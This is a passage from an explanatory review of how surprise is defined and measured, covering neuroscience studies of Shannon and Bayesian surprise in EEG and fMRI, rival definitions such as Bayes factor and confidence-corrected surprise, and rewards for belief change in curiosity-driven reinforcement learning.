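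Wessel and Huber's main finding holds whatever the measure is called. Surprise calculated separately for sights and sounds fitted the EEG better than surprise calculated across both, so unexpected sounds seem to do little to dampen the response to an unexpected shape. The same EEG component also appeared in a second task, after signals to cancel a movement. Participants expected those signals, and the response to them did not fade. When the researchers removed this component from the data, surprise no longer predicted the rest of the signal. They conclude that the component reflects a process that surprise can trigger and that inhibits movement. If so, the frontal P3 is a consequence of surprise and may reveal little about how the brain computes it.

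### Surprising events with nothing to teach

A better way to separate the measures is to include events that are improbable but should not change anyone's beliefs. O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*, asked 17 people to look as quickly as possible at dots that appeared on a circle. Coloured dots clustered around one part of the circle for 10 to 20 trials, then the cluster jumped elsewhere and the dots changed colour. A quarter of all dots were grey and could appear anywhere, and participants knew that these were no help in predicting later dots.

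A grey dot and the first dot of a new colour could both appear in an unexpected place, but only the new colour required participants to update their beliefs. Their eyes were slower to reach both kinds of dot, but stayed longer only on the dots that required an update. The next eye movement after a grey dot took 408 milliseconds on average, compared with 402 on ordinary trials, so participants seem to have ignored the grey dots as instructed.

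In the fMRI scans, activity in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, rose with Shannon surprise. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the KL divergence but showed no detectable effect of Shannon surprise. Parietal activity also predicted how long the eyes took to reach an unexpected dot, while cingulate activity did not. The parietal signal may therefore reflect replanning an eye movement more than surprise in general.

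O'Reilly and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the forecasts of a dot's location before and after each trial. This divergence cannot exceed the KL divergence between the underlying beliefs about the cluster, because different beliefs can produce the same forecast. A more serious problem is that the colour change signalled to participants that they should discard their old beliefs, and the learning model was also reset to a flat distribution at that point. Cingulate activity rose on the first trial of a new colour but not on the next few, although participants were still learning where the new cluster was. An all-or-nothing signal to start again would explain this at least as well as a graded measure of belief change.

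O'Reilly and colleagues call the KL divergence "updating" and consider "Bayesian surprise" a confusing name for it. They point out that people can update without being surprised, for example when they enter a place where they know their old expectations won't apply. Wessel and Huber keep the name, but treat it as a synonym for updating in a stable task like theirs, where an unexpected event normally leads to learning.

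The dispute is partly about words, since the formula is the same whether the KL divergence is called "surprise" or "updating", but it is also about the factual question of whether people react to belief change as they do to improbable events. In O'Reilly and colleagues' experiment, pupils widened with Shannon surprise and, slightly later, narrowed with the KL divergence. Both effects recurred in 18 people in a version of the task without eye movements or colour differences. Eye movements, however, slowed with both measures. The pupil results suggest that "updating" is the better name for what the KL divergence measured in this task, though the case would be stronger if the two measures had also had different effects on reaction times.

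Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016), in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, separated the measures without telling people when to learn. On each trial, 27 participants saw a shape and heard a tone, each predicting either a win or a loss. Only one sense was relevant at any time, and its cue was right 90% of the time. The relevant sense switched five or six times in every 60 trials, and participants had to work out which one it was.

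Suppose a participant thinks shape and tone are equally likely to be the relevant cue. If both cues are good, a loss has a probability of only 10% whichever cue is relevant. A loss would therefore have a Shannon surprise of 2.30 nats but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it would not change the participant's belief about which cue is relevant. If the shape is good and the tone is bad, a win and a loss are equally likely, so each has a Shannon surprise of only 0.69 nats. But a win would raise the participant's belief that shape is the relevant cue from 50% to 90%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.37 nats.

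Participants could learn nothing from half the trials, because the cues matched. Bayesian surprise, in the posterior-weighted form, predicted activity in parts of the midbrain rich in dopamine neurons. After every trial, participants also rated which sense they thought was relevant. Changes in these ratings predicted midbrain activity too, although on one side the effect fell just short of significance. This is useful support because it does not rely on the learning model. However, the scans measured blood oxygen, not dopamine.

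Schwartenbeck and colleagues found that Shannon surprise predicted activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. O'Reilly and colleagues had linked almost the same region to updating and found no effect of Shannon surprise there. The peaks in the two studies are about 15 millimetres apart. The results do not contradict each other completely, because Schwartenbeck and colleagues also found another part of the cingulate where activity followed the difference between people's ratings and the model's predicted changes of belief.

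A third experiment linked Shannon surprise to yet another part of the brain. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020), in *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, had 29 people bet on whether the second of two cards drawn from a deck of ten would be higher or lower than the first. The first card revealed their chance of winning, and the second settled the bet.

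| Study | People | Improbable event | Shannon surprise | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Reilly and colleagues | 17 | Dot in an unexpected place | Posterior parietal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Schwartenbeck and colleagues | 27 | Win or loss against the odds | Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, pre-supplementary motor area | Midbrain |
| Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff | 29 | Card that upset a bet | Insula, striatum | Same as Shannon surprise |

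Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff argue that the KL divergence cannot be computed in their task because the bet ends in certainty. The posterior-weighted form can be computed, and it equals the Shannon surprise, as it did for the television stuck on one picture. The insula and striatum could therefore be responding to either quantity. The researchers measured information gained as the entropy that the second card removed, which is the specific information described in the section on neural coding. They linked this measure to the cerebellum and precuneus.

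### The first 200 milliseconds

Brain responses to unexpected stimuli begin well before the P300. When a repeated sound or touch changes, the EEG usually shows a mismatch response between about 100 and 250 milliseconds later. Ostwald and colleagues modelled this response to touch in 2012. According to *The Somatosensory Mismatch Negativity*, a 2025 review, a model of a Bayesian observer that forgets explained their data better than models of simple change detection or a gradual weakening of the response. Ostwald's team traced the surprise signal to the secondary somatosensory cortex, a region that processes touch, at around 140 milliseconds.

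Gijsen and colleagues extended this work in 2021. They gave 44 people weak and strong electrical pulses on the wrist and analysed the EEG of 40. Each intensity came in runs of varying length, so either could be the expected or the unexpected pulse. This matters because strong and weak pulses would evoke different responses even if both were equally common. Participants only had to count occasional triple pulses, and none reported noticing that the sequence alternated between periods of faster and slower switching.

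The learner that best explained the EEG gradually forgot old pulses and tracked how often each intensity followed the other. It did better than a more elaborate learner designed to infer which switching period was in force. The study then compared three surprise measures computed from the winning learner's beliefs. From about 70 milliseconds, activity in the secondary somatosensory cortex followed confidence-corrected surprise, which is larger when the observer was confident beforehand. From about 140 milliseconds, activity in the primary somatosensory cortex showed signs of prior-weighted Bayesian surprise.

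This order makes sense, because the brain can register a failed prediction before it finishes revising its beliefs. But the evidence for the second signal, Bayesian surprise, is weak. Gijsen and colleagues estimated the probability that each measure was the most common among participants. This probability exceeded 95% for confidence-corrected surprise but ranged from about 70% to 90% for Bayesian surprise. They ran nearly 23,000 model comparisons per participant without correcting for their number, and described the evidence as preliminary.

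The brain regions also differ from those in the earlier study, which placed surprise in the secondary cortex at 140 milliseconds. Since that study predates confidence-corrected surprise, both teams may have recorded the same signal there and given it different names.

Gijsen and colleagues also estimated how quickly the learner forgets. In the best fit for Bayesian surprise, a pulse lost half its influence after 26 further pulses, compared with about 95 for confidence-corrected surprise. This is weak evidence that the brain uses a shorter memory to update its beliefs than to detect failed predictions, because the difference was not statistically significant and the formulas would tend to produce one anyway. As with the P300, Bayesian surprise can fit a response that continues throughout the experiment only if the memory is fairly short. Confidence-corrected surprise has no such limit, and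 it fitted almost equally well across a wide range of memory spans.

The comparison also left out the possibility that the earliest response is adaptation, which involves no learning and also fitted the initial burst of firing in the superior colliculus. Poublan-Couzardot, Lecaignard and colleagues (2023), in *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings*, tested this explanation on 82 people who read a newspaper or watched a silent film while tones played. Adaptation best explained the mismatch response from 90 milliseconds to somewhere between 150 and 190. Bayesian learning was better only briefly afterwards, at 170 to 180 milliseconds in one group and 200 to 220 in the other. These results include only participants with clear enough recordings, because simulations could not distinguish the models when the signal was too weak. If touch works like hearing, at least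 some of the signal that Gijsen and colleagues found at 70 milliseconds could be adaptation.

Mousavi, Kiani and Aghajan (2022), in *Spatiotemporal Signatures of Surprise Captured by Magnetoencephalography*, tried to decode Shannon, Bayesian and confidence-corrected surprise from brain signals, rather than predict the signals from surprise. They reanalysed MEG recordings of 18 people who had each heard about 405 syllables. One syllable made up two thirds of the sequence and another made up the rest. The middle part of the response and sensors over the left and right fronto-central regions were the most informative.

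Successful decoding does not show which measure the brain uses, because all three measures were computed from the same learner and tend to rise together. A decoder could also do fairly well just by telling the two syllables apart, because the rare syllable was always the same sound within the block. Gijsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using each intensity as both the rare and the common stimulus.

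### Agreement across tasks and methods

The most repeatable result is that a late positive voltage over the middle of the scalp is larger when an event is less probable. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (2019) compared two situations. In one, a rare outcome meant the environment had changed, so people should learn a lot from it. In the other, it was a one-off that they should ignore. The voltage rose after rare outcomes in both situations, but its relation to learning differed between them. *Bayesian prior uncertainty and surprisal elicit distinct neural patterns during sound localization* (2025) found activity related to surprisal in the same time range when people judged where a sound came from. Larger responses between about 100 and 300 milliseconds accompanied less reliance on prior expectations, so the signal is somewhat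 connected to how people weigh new evidence.

Support for belief change is less consistent, partly because many experiments test only one measure. *Physical but not virtual presence of others potentiates implicit and explicit learning* (2022) found that Bayesian surprise correlated with EEG responses to sounds in three separate periods between about 60 and 560 milliseconds. This result is hard to interpret without a rival measure, because Shannon surprise might have correlated with the responses in the same periods.

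Taking the observer's confidence into account makes a test more informative, because greater confidence in a forecast reduces Bayesian surprise, increases confidence-corrected surprise and leaves Shannon surprise unchanged. *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning* (2020) used surprise and confidence as separate predictors of MEG responses. Surprise increased the responses and confidence reduced some of them, as expected if the responses follow the size of the belief update. This is some of the best evidence for a signal like Bayesian surprise, but it conflicts with the early response to touch, which seemed to grow with confidence.

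Two papers from 2025 study responses to new evidence but do not directly test the KL divergence. *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* distinguished EEG signals for a person's current belief from signals for the latest change in it. It measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. The same change in log odds can correspond to very different amounts of Bayesian surprise. An increase of 1 can take belief from 50% to 73%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.111 nats, or from 95% to 98%, a Bayesian surprise of only 0.013 nats. *Rapid computation of high-level visual surprise* defined surprise as how differently an artificial neural network represents the expected image and the one that appeared, and did not measure belief.

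The locations found with fMRI have not replicated, and the results can change even between versions of one task. *Neural and behavioural differences in multisensory statistical and reinforcement learning across development* (2026) found activity related to surprise in the angular gyrus and the middle cingulate cortex when children judged whether stimuli matched, but none when children chose between responses. The tasks in the three adult experiments in the table above differed much more, involving eye movements, cues about money and card bets. Their different brain maps could reflect different kinds of surprise or different tasks. Scanning the same people in both O'Reilly's task and Schwartenbeck's would help settle which.

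## Competing definitions of surprise since 2013

Psychologists and neuroscientists often use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argued that they depend on different processes. Something is novel if nothing in memory is close enough to it, and surprising if it contradicts an expectation, even if it is familiar. For example, a driver who has just pressed the unlock button is surprised to find the car door locked, although locked doors are familiar.

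In some oddball experiments, the rare sound among simple tones is a cow's moo. Researchers call part of the brain's response the "novelty P3", but Barto and colleagues attribute it to surprise rather than novelty, because the participants have all heard a cow before. They also reject the common practice in machine learning of calling any improbable input novel. An event that happened only once, years ago, may be very unlikely to happen again, but anyone who remembers it would recognise it.

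Bayesian surprise passes their test for surprise, because a prior is a kind of expectation. Their reservation is about when it arises.

### Surprise before or after learning

In the best-known model of conditioning, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, an animal learns because something surprises it. Suppose a tone and a light come just before a puff of air to the eye. After each puff, the strength of the association between signal i and the puff changes by

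ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − V)

Here V is the animal's expectation of the puff from all the signals together, λ is the highest expectation the puff can support, and αᵢ and β set the speed of learning. The difference λ − V is the surprise. If the tone already predicts the puff fully, this difference is zero, and the animal learns nothing about a light that the experimenter adds later. Leon Kamin had observed this failure to learn in animals.

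Barto and colleagues describe Bayesian surprise as a result of learning, not its direct cause, because an observer has to work out the posterior before comparing it with the prior.

The observer could still use the update to decide what to do next. Itti and Baldi's model of eye movements predicts that people will look at places on the screen that produce large updates, and looking there provides more evidence. Barto and colleagues also note that surprise can make an observer less confident, so that later observations count for more. Although an update cannot cause itself, it can therefore speed up later learning.

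Prediction errors and Bayesian surprise can even belong to the same process. The Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking a quantity from noisy readings, multiplies each prediction error by a factor that depends on how far to trust the reading. For Gaussian quantities, the result is the exact Bayesian update. A brain that learned this way would compute the prediction error before changing its belief. The objection therefore counts against Bayesian surprise as the trigger for learning, but not as a signal that learning has happened.

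### Detecting a change

Surprise might also help an observer decide when to discard old beliefs. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friend who comes to a coffee shop from work at about the same time every day, until a new bridge opens and the friend starts arriving earlier. Someone waiting there has to work out whether an early arrival is chance or a new routine. This environment is volatile, meaning that its hidden parameters can change abruptly.

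Their measure, the Bayes factor surprise, compares how probable the observation is after a change with how probable it is without one:

Bayes factor surprise = P(D | initial prior) / P(D | current belief)

Suppose a commuter estimates, based on a thousand trips, that her bus is on time 90% of the time. Before each trip, there is a 1% chance that the operator has changed the timetable, in which case every on-time rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A late bus has a probability of 0.1 under her current belief and 0.5 after a change, so its Bayes factor surprise is 0.5/0.1, or 5. For an on-time bus, it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

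Liakoni and colleagues proved that the exact Bayesian update in such an environment is a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief, updated) + γ × (initial prior, updated)

γ = mS/(1 + mS), with m = c/(1 − c)

Here S is the Bayes factor surprise and c is the chance of a change before each observation. The weight γ is also the probability that a change has just happened. A late bus raises this probability from 1% to 4.8%, and a punctual one lowers it to 0.56%. After two late buses in a row, the probability that the timetable changed during those trips is 28%, and after three it is 74%. The commuter gradually abandons the old estimate without having to decide that it is obsolete.

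Bayes factor surprise and Bayesian surprise differ most clearly on the first trip. For a commuter with a flat prior, the Bayesian surprise is 0.19 nats, but the Bayes factor surprise is exactly 1 because the current belief is still the initial prior. The contrast reverses after a thousand trips, when a late bus has a Bayes factor surprise of 5 but a Bayesian surprise of only 0.0045 nats if the commuter is certain that the timetable never changes.

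Shannon surprise is harder to separate from the Bayes factor. If every observation is equally probable after a change, as in the bus example, the two measures rank observations in the same order. An experiment can separate them only if some observations are more probable than others after a change. Suppose the friend has been arriving at about 5.40, but after any change of routine the most likely arrival time is 5.30. Arrivals at 5.30 and 5.50 are both ten minutes from the current prediction. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 5.5 minutes under the current routine and 11.2 minutes after a change, the Bayes factor surprise is 2.6 for 5.30 and 0.52 for 5.50, so only the earlier arrival suggests a change. Shannon surprise is higher for 5.50, which is improbable under both the current routine and a new one. Liakoni and colleagues proposed an experiment on this principle, comparing responses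 such as pupil size on trials with equal errors and equal confidence.

The exact update takes more and more computation over time, because the observer has to track every moment at which the last change might have occurred. In simulations, a particle filter with only 20 particles came close to the exact answer. All the methods need an estimate of how often changes happen. In one low-noise simulation, every algorithm did much worse when changes were more frequent than estimated.

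The right response to a rare event also depends on what else could have caused it. A bus may be late because of a burst water main, which is no reason to expect a late bus tomorrow. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* compared two settings and found that larger P300 responses went with more learning when people expected lasting changes, but with less when they expected one-off oddities. A measure that ignores these alternatives cannot set the speed of learning correctly in both settings.

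### Two versions of Bayesian surprise

Baldi defined surprise for an unchanging world, where the belief after one observation serves as the prior for the next. In a volatile environment, that belief and the next prior differ. Before the next bus comes, the commuter should allow for the 1% chance of a new timetable by mixing 99% of the belief from the last trip with 1% of the initial prior. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that Bayesian surprise could measure the change in belief from either the unmixed belief or the mixture. The choice greatly affects how surprising a late bus is after a thousand trips.

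| Starting point | Posterior-weighted, in nats | Prior-weighted, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from the last trip, allowing for a change | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Belief from the last trip, unmixed | 51 | 0.053 |

The figure is 51 nats because the unmixed belief assigns almost no probability to the bus being on time only 30% of the time, while the updated belief allows for a new timetable under which a 30% rate is quite possible. The posterior-weighted form penalizes this mismatch very heavily. Modirshanechi and colleagues use the prior-weighted form, in which the mismatch barely affects the result.

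Starting from the mixture seems better for measuring what an observation taught someone. If the commuter oversleeps and never learns whether the bus was late, surprise should be zero, and it is zero when measured from the mixture. It is about 0.01 nats when measured from the unmixed belief, even in the prior-weighted form, because time has passed and the timetable might have changed. The surveillance camera described earlier also measures surprise after its forgetting step.

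Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that the mixture is closer to Baldi's original definition, but find the unmixed version more intuitive for neuroscience. Some behavioural evidence supports their preference. In experiments by Nassar and colleagues, people predicting a number did not seem to allow for a change beforehand, although they considered one after seeing the result. Such people would hold the unmixed belief when the observation arrived.

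### Confidence and predictions

Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, distinguish unlikely events from unexpected ones because, in their view, surprise requires commitment to a belief. A shopper who parks next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate sees an unlikely combination, but it violates no expectation. The same BMW would be surprising in a company car park where a little red car is parked in that space every morning.

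Their confidence-corrected surprise compares the observer's current belief with the belief of a naive learner, who started with a flat prior and has seen only the latest observation:

confidence-corrected surprise = KL(current belief ‖ naive learner's posterior)

They illustrate it with colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. In a numerical version, each hypothesis gives one candidate a 97% chance and the others 1% each. Ann puts 75% of her belief on the first candidate and 25% on the second. Carl has no idea and puts 25% on each of the four. The company appoints the second candidate, whom both had given a 25% chance.

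| Measure, in nats | Ann | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian surprise | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 2.90 | 2.08 |

Only confidence-corrected surprise is higher for Ann, who had expected someone else, than for her colleague, so it matches the ordinary sense of "surprise" better than the other two measures do. But both colleagues learned the same amount, so the example does not show that Bayesian surprise measures learning poorly.

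Confidence-corrected surprise also avoids the timing problem, because the observer can calculate it before updating. Faraji and colleagues use it to set the maximum size of the next update. In a simulated task where a hidden average sometimes jumped, their rule beat every fixed learning rate and nearly matched a method that used information about how often jumps occur. When jumps were very rare, the rule did noticeably worse because it kept overreacting to noise.

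Comparing the observer with a naive learner makes the result depend on how one describes the hypotheses, because a prior that is flat over a coin's probability of heads is not flat over the odds. Bayesian surprise does not have this problem. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest replacing the flat prior with the observer's own initial prior, which removes the dependence but requires knowing that prior.

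Kolossa and colleagues' postdictive surprise, from 2015, measures how far an observation moves the observer's forecast of future observations:

postdictive surprise = KL(new forecast ‖ old forecast)

This is the posterior-weighted version; some authors reverse the order of the distributions. When tails comes up in the two-coin example from the first section, the forecast of heads on the next toss falls from 70% to 57%. The postdictive surprise is 0.057 bits, compared with a Bayesian surprise of 0.350 bits. The observer has learned a lot about the type of coin, but both types land heads at least half the time, so the forecast changes less. Postdictive surprise suits models such as neural networks, whose parameters have no meaning of their own and are hard to compare directly. It is less suitable when the observer wants to know about the hypotheses themselves.

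### Eighteen definitions

In 2022, Modirshanechi and colleagues published a taxonomy of surprise measures. They analysed ten measures, eight of which have two versions in a volatile environment, for a total of 18 definitions. Earlier writers had distinguished "puzzlement", when an observation is hard to make sense of, from "enlightenment", when it changes beliefs. The taxonomy divides puzzlement into three families and treats enlightenment as a fourth.

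| Family | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How improbable the observation was, or how far it fell from the forecast | Shannon surprise, absolute and squared prediction errors |
| Change-point detection | How strongly the observation suggests a change | Bayes factor surprise |
| Confidence correction | How strongly the observation conflicts with a confident belief | Confidence-corrected surprise |
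| Information gain | How far beliefs or forecasts moved | Bayesian surprise, postdictive surprise |

The more useful part for experimenters is a set of proofs about which definitions an experiment can tell apart. Two measures are indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does, because any brain response that is a function of one is then also a function of the other. For example, the state prediction error, a measure from research on reward learning, is 1 minus the probability of what happened. It equals 1 − e^(−S), where S is Shannon surprise in nats. This rises whenever S does, so no experiment can separate the two.

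Other pairs of definitions are indistinguishable only under certain conditions. Shannon surprise and Bayes factor surprise rank observations in the same order whenever the initial prior makes all observations equally probable. Modirshanechi and colleagues checked about twenty published studies, and in all but two the participants' presumed initial prior met this condition. The studies that met it therefore cannot show whether a response that follows Shannon surprise is really a signal that the world has changed.

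In these proofs, two measures are equivalent if they produce the same ranking. A linear regression can still fit one better than the other, because its relationship to the data may be closer to a straight line. Rank correlations avoid this problem because they depend only on the ranking.

Measures of surprise that rise and fall together within a sequence can still give very different summaries of it. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, 195 people rated the unpredictability of 300 sequences of noises and animal calls, each about seven seconds long. Within a sequence, Shannon surprise and the logarithm of Bayesian surprise usually had a correlation above 0.9. But the average Shannon surprise of a sequence had a correlation above 0.6 with the ratings, compared with only 0.25 for the logarithm of Bayesian surprise.

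This favours Shannon surprise as a measure of perceived unpredictability, but the question gave it an advantage. Listeners had to say whether they knew exactly what was coming next, which tests prediction, not learning. The version of Bayesian surprise was also rough, since it compared the average and spread of sound energy before and after each new moment, with no explicit hypotheses about what produced the sounds.

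### The stubborn observer

The most common complaint about Bayesian surprise is that it becomes too insensitive as an observer gains experience. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the example of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for a particle of its class. Physicists already had so much data on particle lifespans that one more observation would hardly have moved their beliefs, so a physicist relying on Bayesian surprise might have dismissed a major discovery as an anomaly. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) likewise rejects belief-based measures as too insensitive for judging creative work when prior knowledge is large.

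Bayesian surprise at a late bus falls as the commuter gains experience, while Shannon surprise stays the same, as with the rare tones in the oddball task. In each row of the table, the commuter expects 90% of buses to be on time and believes the timetable never changes.

| Trips behind the estimate | Bayesian surprise, late bus | Shannon surprise, late bus | Confidence-corrected, late bus | Confidence-corrected, punctual bus |
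|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.374 | 2.30 | 3.44 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 2.30 | 3.77 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 2.30 | 4.86 | 2.65 |

Confidence-corrected surprise avoids the decline but overcompensates. As the commuter gains experience, a bus that arrives exactly when expected becomes more than three times as surprising. This increase does not occur in Faraji and colleagues' simulation with a jumping average, because they keep the width of the observer's belief fixed.

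Bayesian surprise should decline with experience if the world is stable and the hypotheses are adequate. Under those conditions, an observer who still made large updates after a thousand observations would be learning badly.

If the world is unstable, the remedy is to include change among the hypotheses. With a 1% chance of a new timetable before each trip, a late bus has a Bayesian surprise of 0.052 nats after a thousand trips, more than ten times the figure in the table. The surprise never falls below about 0.047 nats, however long the record grows, because a late bus always makes it more probable that the timetable has changed.

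The J particle example relies on an inadequate set of hypotheses. An observer who considers only the average lifespan of known particles will learn little from one exception. But if the observer had given one chance in a thousand to the existence of a new kind of particle, under which such a long life was a million times more probable, the observation would make the new kind almost certain, with a Bayesian surprise of 6.9 nats. A long record of ordinary particles need not have ruled out the new kind beforehand.

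This reply only partly answers the objection. Someone still has to think of the new kind of particle beforehand, and Bayesian surprise does not reveal that a hypothesis is missing, as with the coin that alternated between heads and tails. The rival measures do not reliably reveal this either. An observer who considers only fixed biases assigns each toss of that coin a probability of about one half, so Shannon surprise is the same as expected for a fair coin and the Bayes factor surprise stays close to 1.

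Dividing Bayesian surprise by the expected information gain is another way to keep it from fading as the record grows. In every row of the table, a late bus brings about nine times the expected gain. But with a long record this ratio is (1 − P)/P, where P is the probability of the outcome, so it ranks outcomes exactly as Shannon surprise does and loses what made Bayesian surprise different.

### Mutual Information Surprise

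Wang and colleagues propose a measure for machines that choose inputs and observe outputs, such as sensors that visit places and record pollution. It estimates the mutual information between inputs and outputs, then checks how much the estimate changes when m new observations join the n earlier ones:

Mutual Information Surprise = Î(n+m) − Î(n)

A large rise means that the new data have clarified how outputs depend on inputs. A fall, or too small a rise, suggests that learning has stalled or that the data have become noisier. The measure triggers a reaction when the change leaves the range

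log[(n+m)/n] ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n+m)/(n+m)

where ρ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 100 earlier observations, 20 new ones and ρ at 10%, the range runs from −0.25 to 0.62 nats.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a simple rule that outputs the remainder when the input is divided by 10. The measure stayed within its range while the system explored new inputs normally. It fell below the range when the system received the same input a hundred times or received random outputs, and rose above it when noise disappeared or a new region produced new outputs. Shannon surprise and their version of Bayesian surprise fluctuated without a clear pattern in most of these cases.

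That comparison is not a fair test of Bayesian surprise. Wang and colleagues used postdictive surprise instead, computed from a model that assumes a smooth curve, although the true outputs climb from 0 to 9 and then drop back. The poor results may therefore reflect a bad choice of hypotheses. The proof behind the range also assumes far more possible outputs than observations, but most of the tests had ten possible outputs and started with 100 observations, so the researchers had to adjust the formula.

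A more realistic simulation had ten mobile sensors mapping pollution that spread, decayed and gained a new source every 50 steps. Adding a policy based on the new measure cut the average error of four sampling methods by 24% to 76%. For the method guided by Bayesian surprise, the error fell from 2.79 to 0.87. Without the policy, giving that method two and a half times as many samples lowered its error only to 2.72.

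These gains are large, but they come from the whole policy. When the relation between place and pollution seems to have changed, the policy splits the data into old and new, runs a model for each side by side, and later discards one. The sampling methods had no comparable way to drop outdated data. An observer whose hypotheses include change would also learn to discount old readings, but the simulation did not include one.

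A long record affects the new measure too, because two new observations change the estimate less when they join a thousand earlier ones than when they join a hundred. The alarm remains usable because Wang and colleagues' range also narrows, from about 0.16 nats on either side of its centre to 0.024. Much of the benefit that they attribute to the measure comes from this narrowing.

Their policy also never responds to a single observation, because the formula for the range does not work when m is 1 and because any single reading could be an error. This is sensible for a noisy sensor, but it means the policy would not have responded to a single sighting of the J particle.

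## Belief change as a reward for curious learners since 1995

A measure of how much an observer has learned can also help a computer program decide what to do next. If the program receives a reward whenever an observation changes its beliefs, it will tend to return to situations where it learned something. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) described such a program in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, seven years before Baldi defined surprise.

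Their program uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually finds a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much as possible over time. The rewards usually come from a task, such as winning a game. Storck and colleagues set no task and rewarded the program only for learning how its surroundings work. It repeats five steps:

1. It notes its current state, such as its position in a maze, and chooses an action.
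2. It observes which state comes next.
3. It updates its estimate of how often that action leads from that state to each of the others, which is simply the proportion of past attempts.
4. It measures how far the estimate has moved and counts the result as a reward.
5. It adjusts the value it gives to the action, using the reward and the best value available in the next state.

The last step passes rewards back along the route that led to them, so the program learns to cross uninformative places to reach informative ones.

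Storck and colleagues proposed three measures of the movement in step 4: the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the change in entropy, and KL(new estimate‖old estimate). The KL version compares forecasts of the next state, so it is closer to postdictive surprise than to Bayesian surprise about a set of hypotheses.

The KL divergence is infinite when a next state appears for the first time, because the old estimate gave it a probability of zero, so Storck and colleagues left out any term containing a zero. Suppose an action has led to familiar states four times and then leads somewhere new. The familiar states' share falls from 1 to 0.8, and the remaining terms add up to 0.8 × log 0.8, or −0.18 nats. The program therefore receives a negative reward for the most informative outcome it could have had. Starting every count at 1, as a flat prior does, would have avoided this flaw.

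They tested the program in a world with ten states and ten actions. In nine of the states, nine actions do nothing and the tenth leads to the next state. In the last state, every action leads to a random state, so that is the only place with much to learn. The table shows the program's total error, which is the sum of the KL divergences between its estimates and the true probabilities. It covers only the two versions that worked best, and the KL version was not one of them.

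| Actions taken | Random choice | Reward for entropy change | Reward for probability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 32,768 | 3.43 | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The curious program does far worse than random choice at first, because it needs time to find where it can learn. In a version with a hundred states, it came close to complete knowledge after 26 million actions, compared with 1.6 billion for random choice. The test favors the curious program, though, because random choice is a weak baseline and the world has a single informative place, which is what the program looks for.

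### Who came first

Jürgen Schmidhuber gives his own history of these ideas in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He lists a 1990 reward for prediction error, a 1991 reward for improvements in prediction, and the 1995 reward, which he describes as the relative entropy (another name for the KL divergence) between the agent's prior and posterior.

Schmidhuber has a good claim to the idea of rewarding a learner for the KL divergence between its successive estimates. The 1995 paper already used the posterior-weighted direction of the divergence, which Itti and Baldi adopted only in 2005. Schmidhuber's claim to Bayesian surprise as a general measure is weaker. The 1995 program held a single estimate for each action, with no probabilities over rival hypotheses, and so had no prior or posterior in Bayes' sense. The formula was also not new in 1995. Baldi contributed a definition that applies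 to any observer with a prior, along with exact formulas for common cases.

### Two lights

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that a learner rewarded for prediction error can become fixed on random noise, because its prediction error there stays high. This is known as the noisy TV problem. Rewarding belief change should prevent it.

Suppose a program can look at either of two lights. One is red or green at random, and the other is always green. The program starts with a flat prior about how often each light is green, and so far the random light has been red and green equally often. The table gives the program's reward in nats for one more look at each light, with prediction error measured as Shannon surprise and belief change as Bayesian surprise.

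| Earlier looks | Random light, prediction error | Random light, belief change | Steady light, prediction error | Steady light, belief change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0000005 |

A program rewarded for prediction error gets 0.69 nats every time it looks at the random light, so its reward gives it no incentive to look elsewhere. If it is rewarded for belief change instead, the random light gives very little reward after a thousand looks, and a light it has never seen gives nearly 400 times as much.

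Yet the random light still yields about a thousand times more reward than the steady one, because its exact proportion of green takes much longer to learn. With only these two lights to choose from, the program would spend nearly all its time on the random one. Storck and colleagues' program similarly learned to head for the random state. A reward for belief change therefore draws a learner away from noise only if there is something better to learn or a task to do.

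### When noise keeps paying

The decline in the table also assumes that the program updates its beliefs exactly and never forgets what it has learned. Real programs often don't meet these conditions, and noise can then keep producing reward indefinitely.

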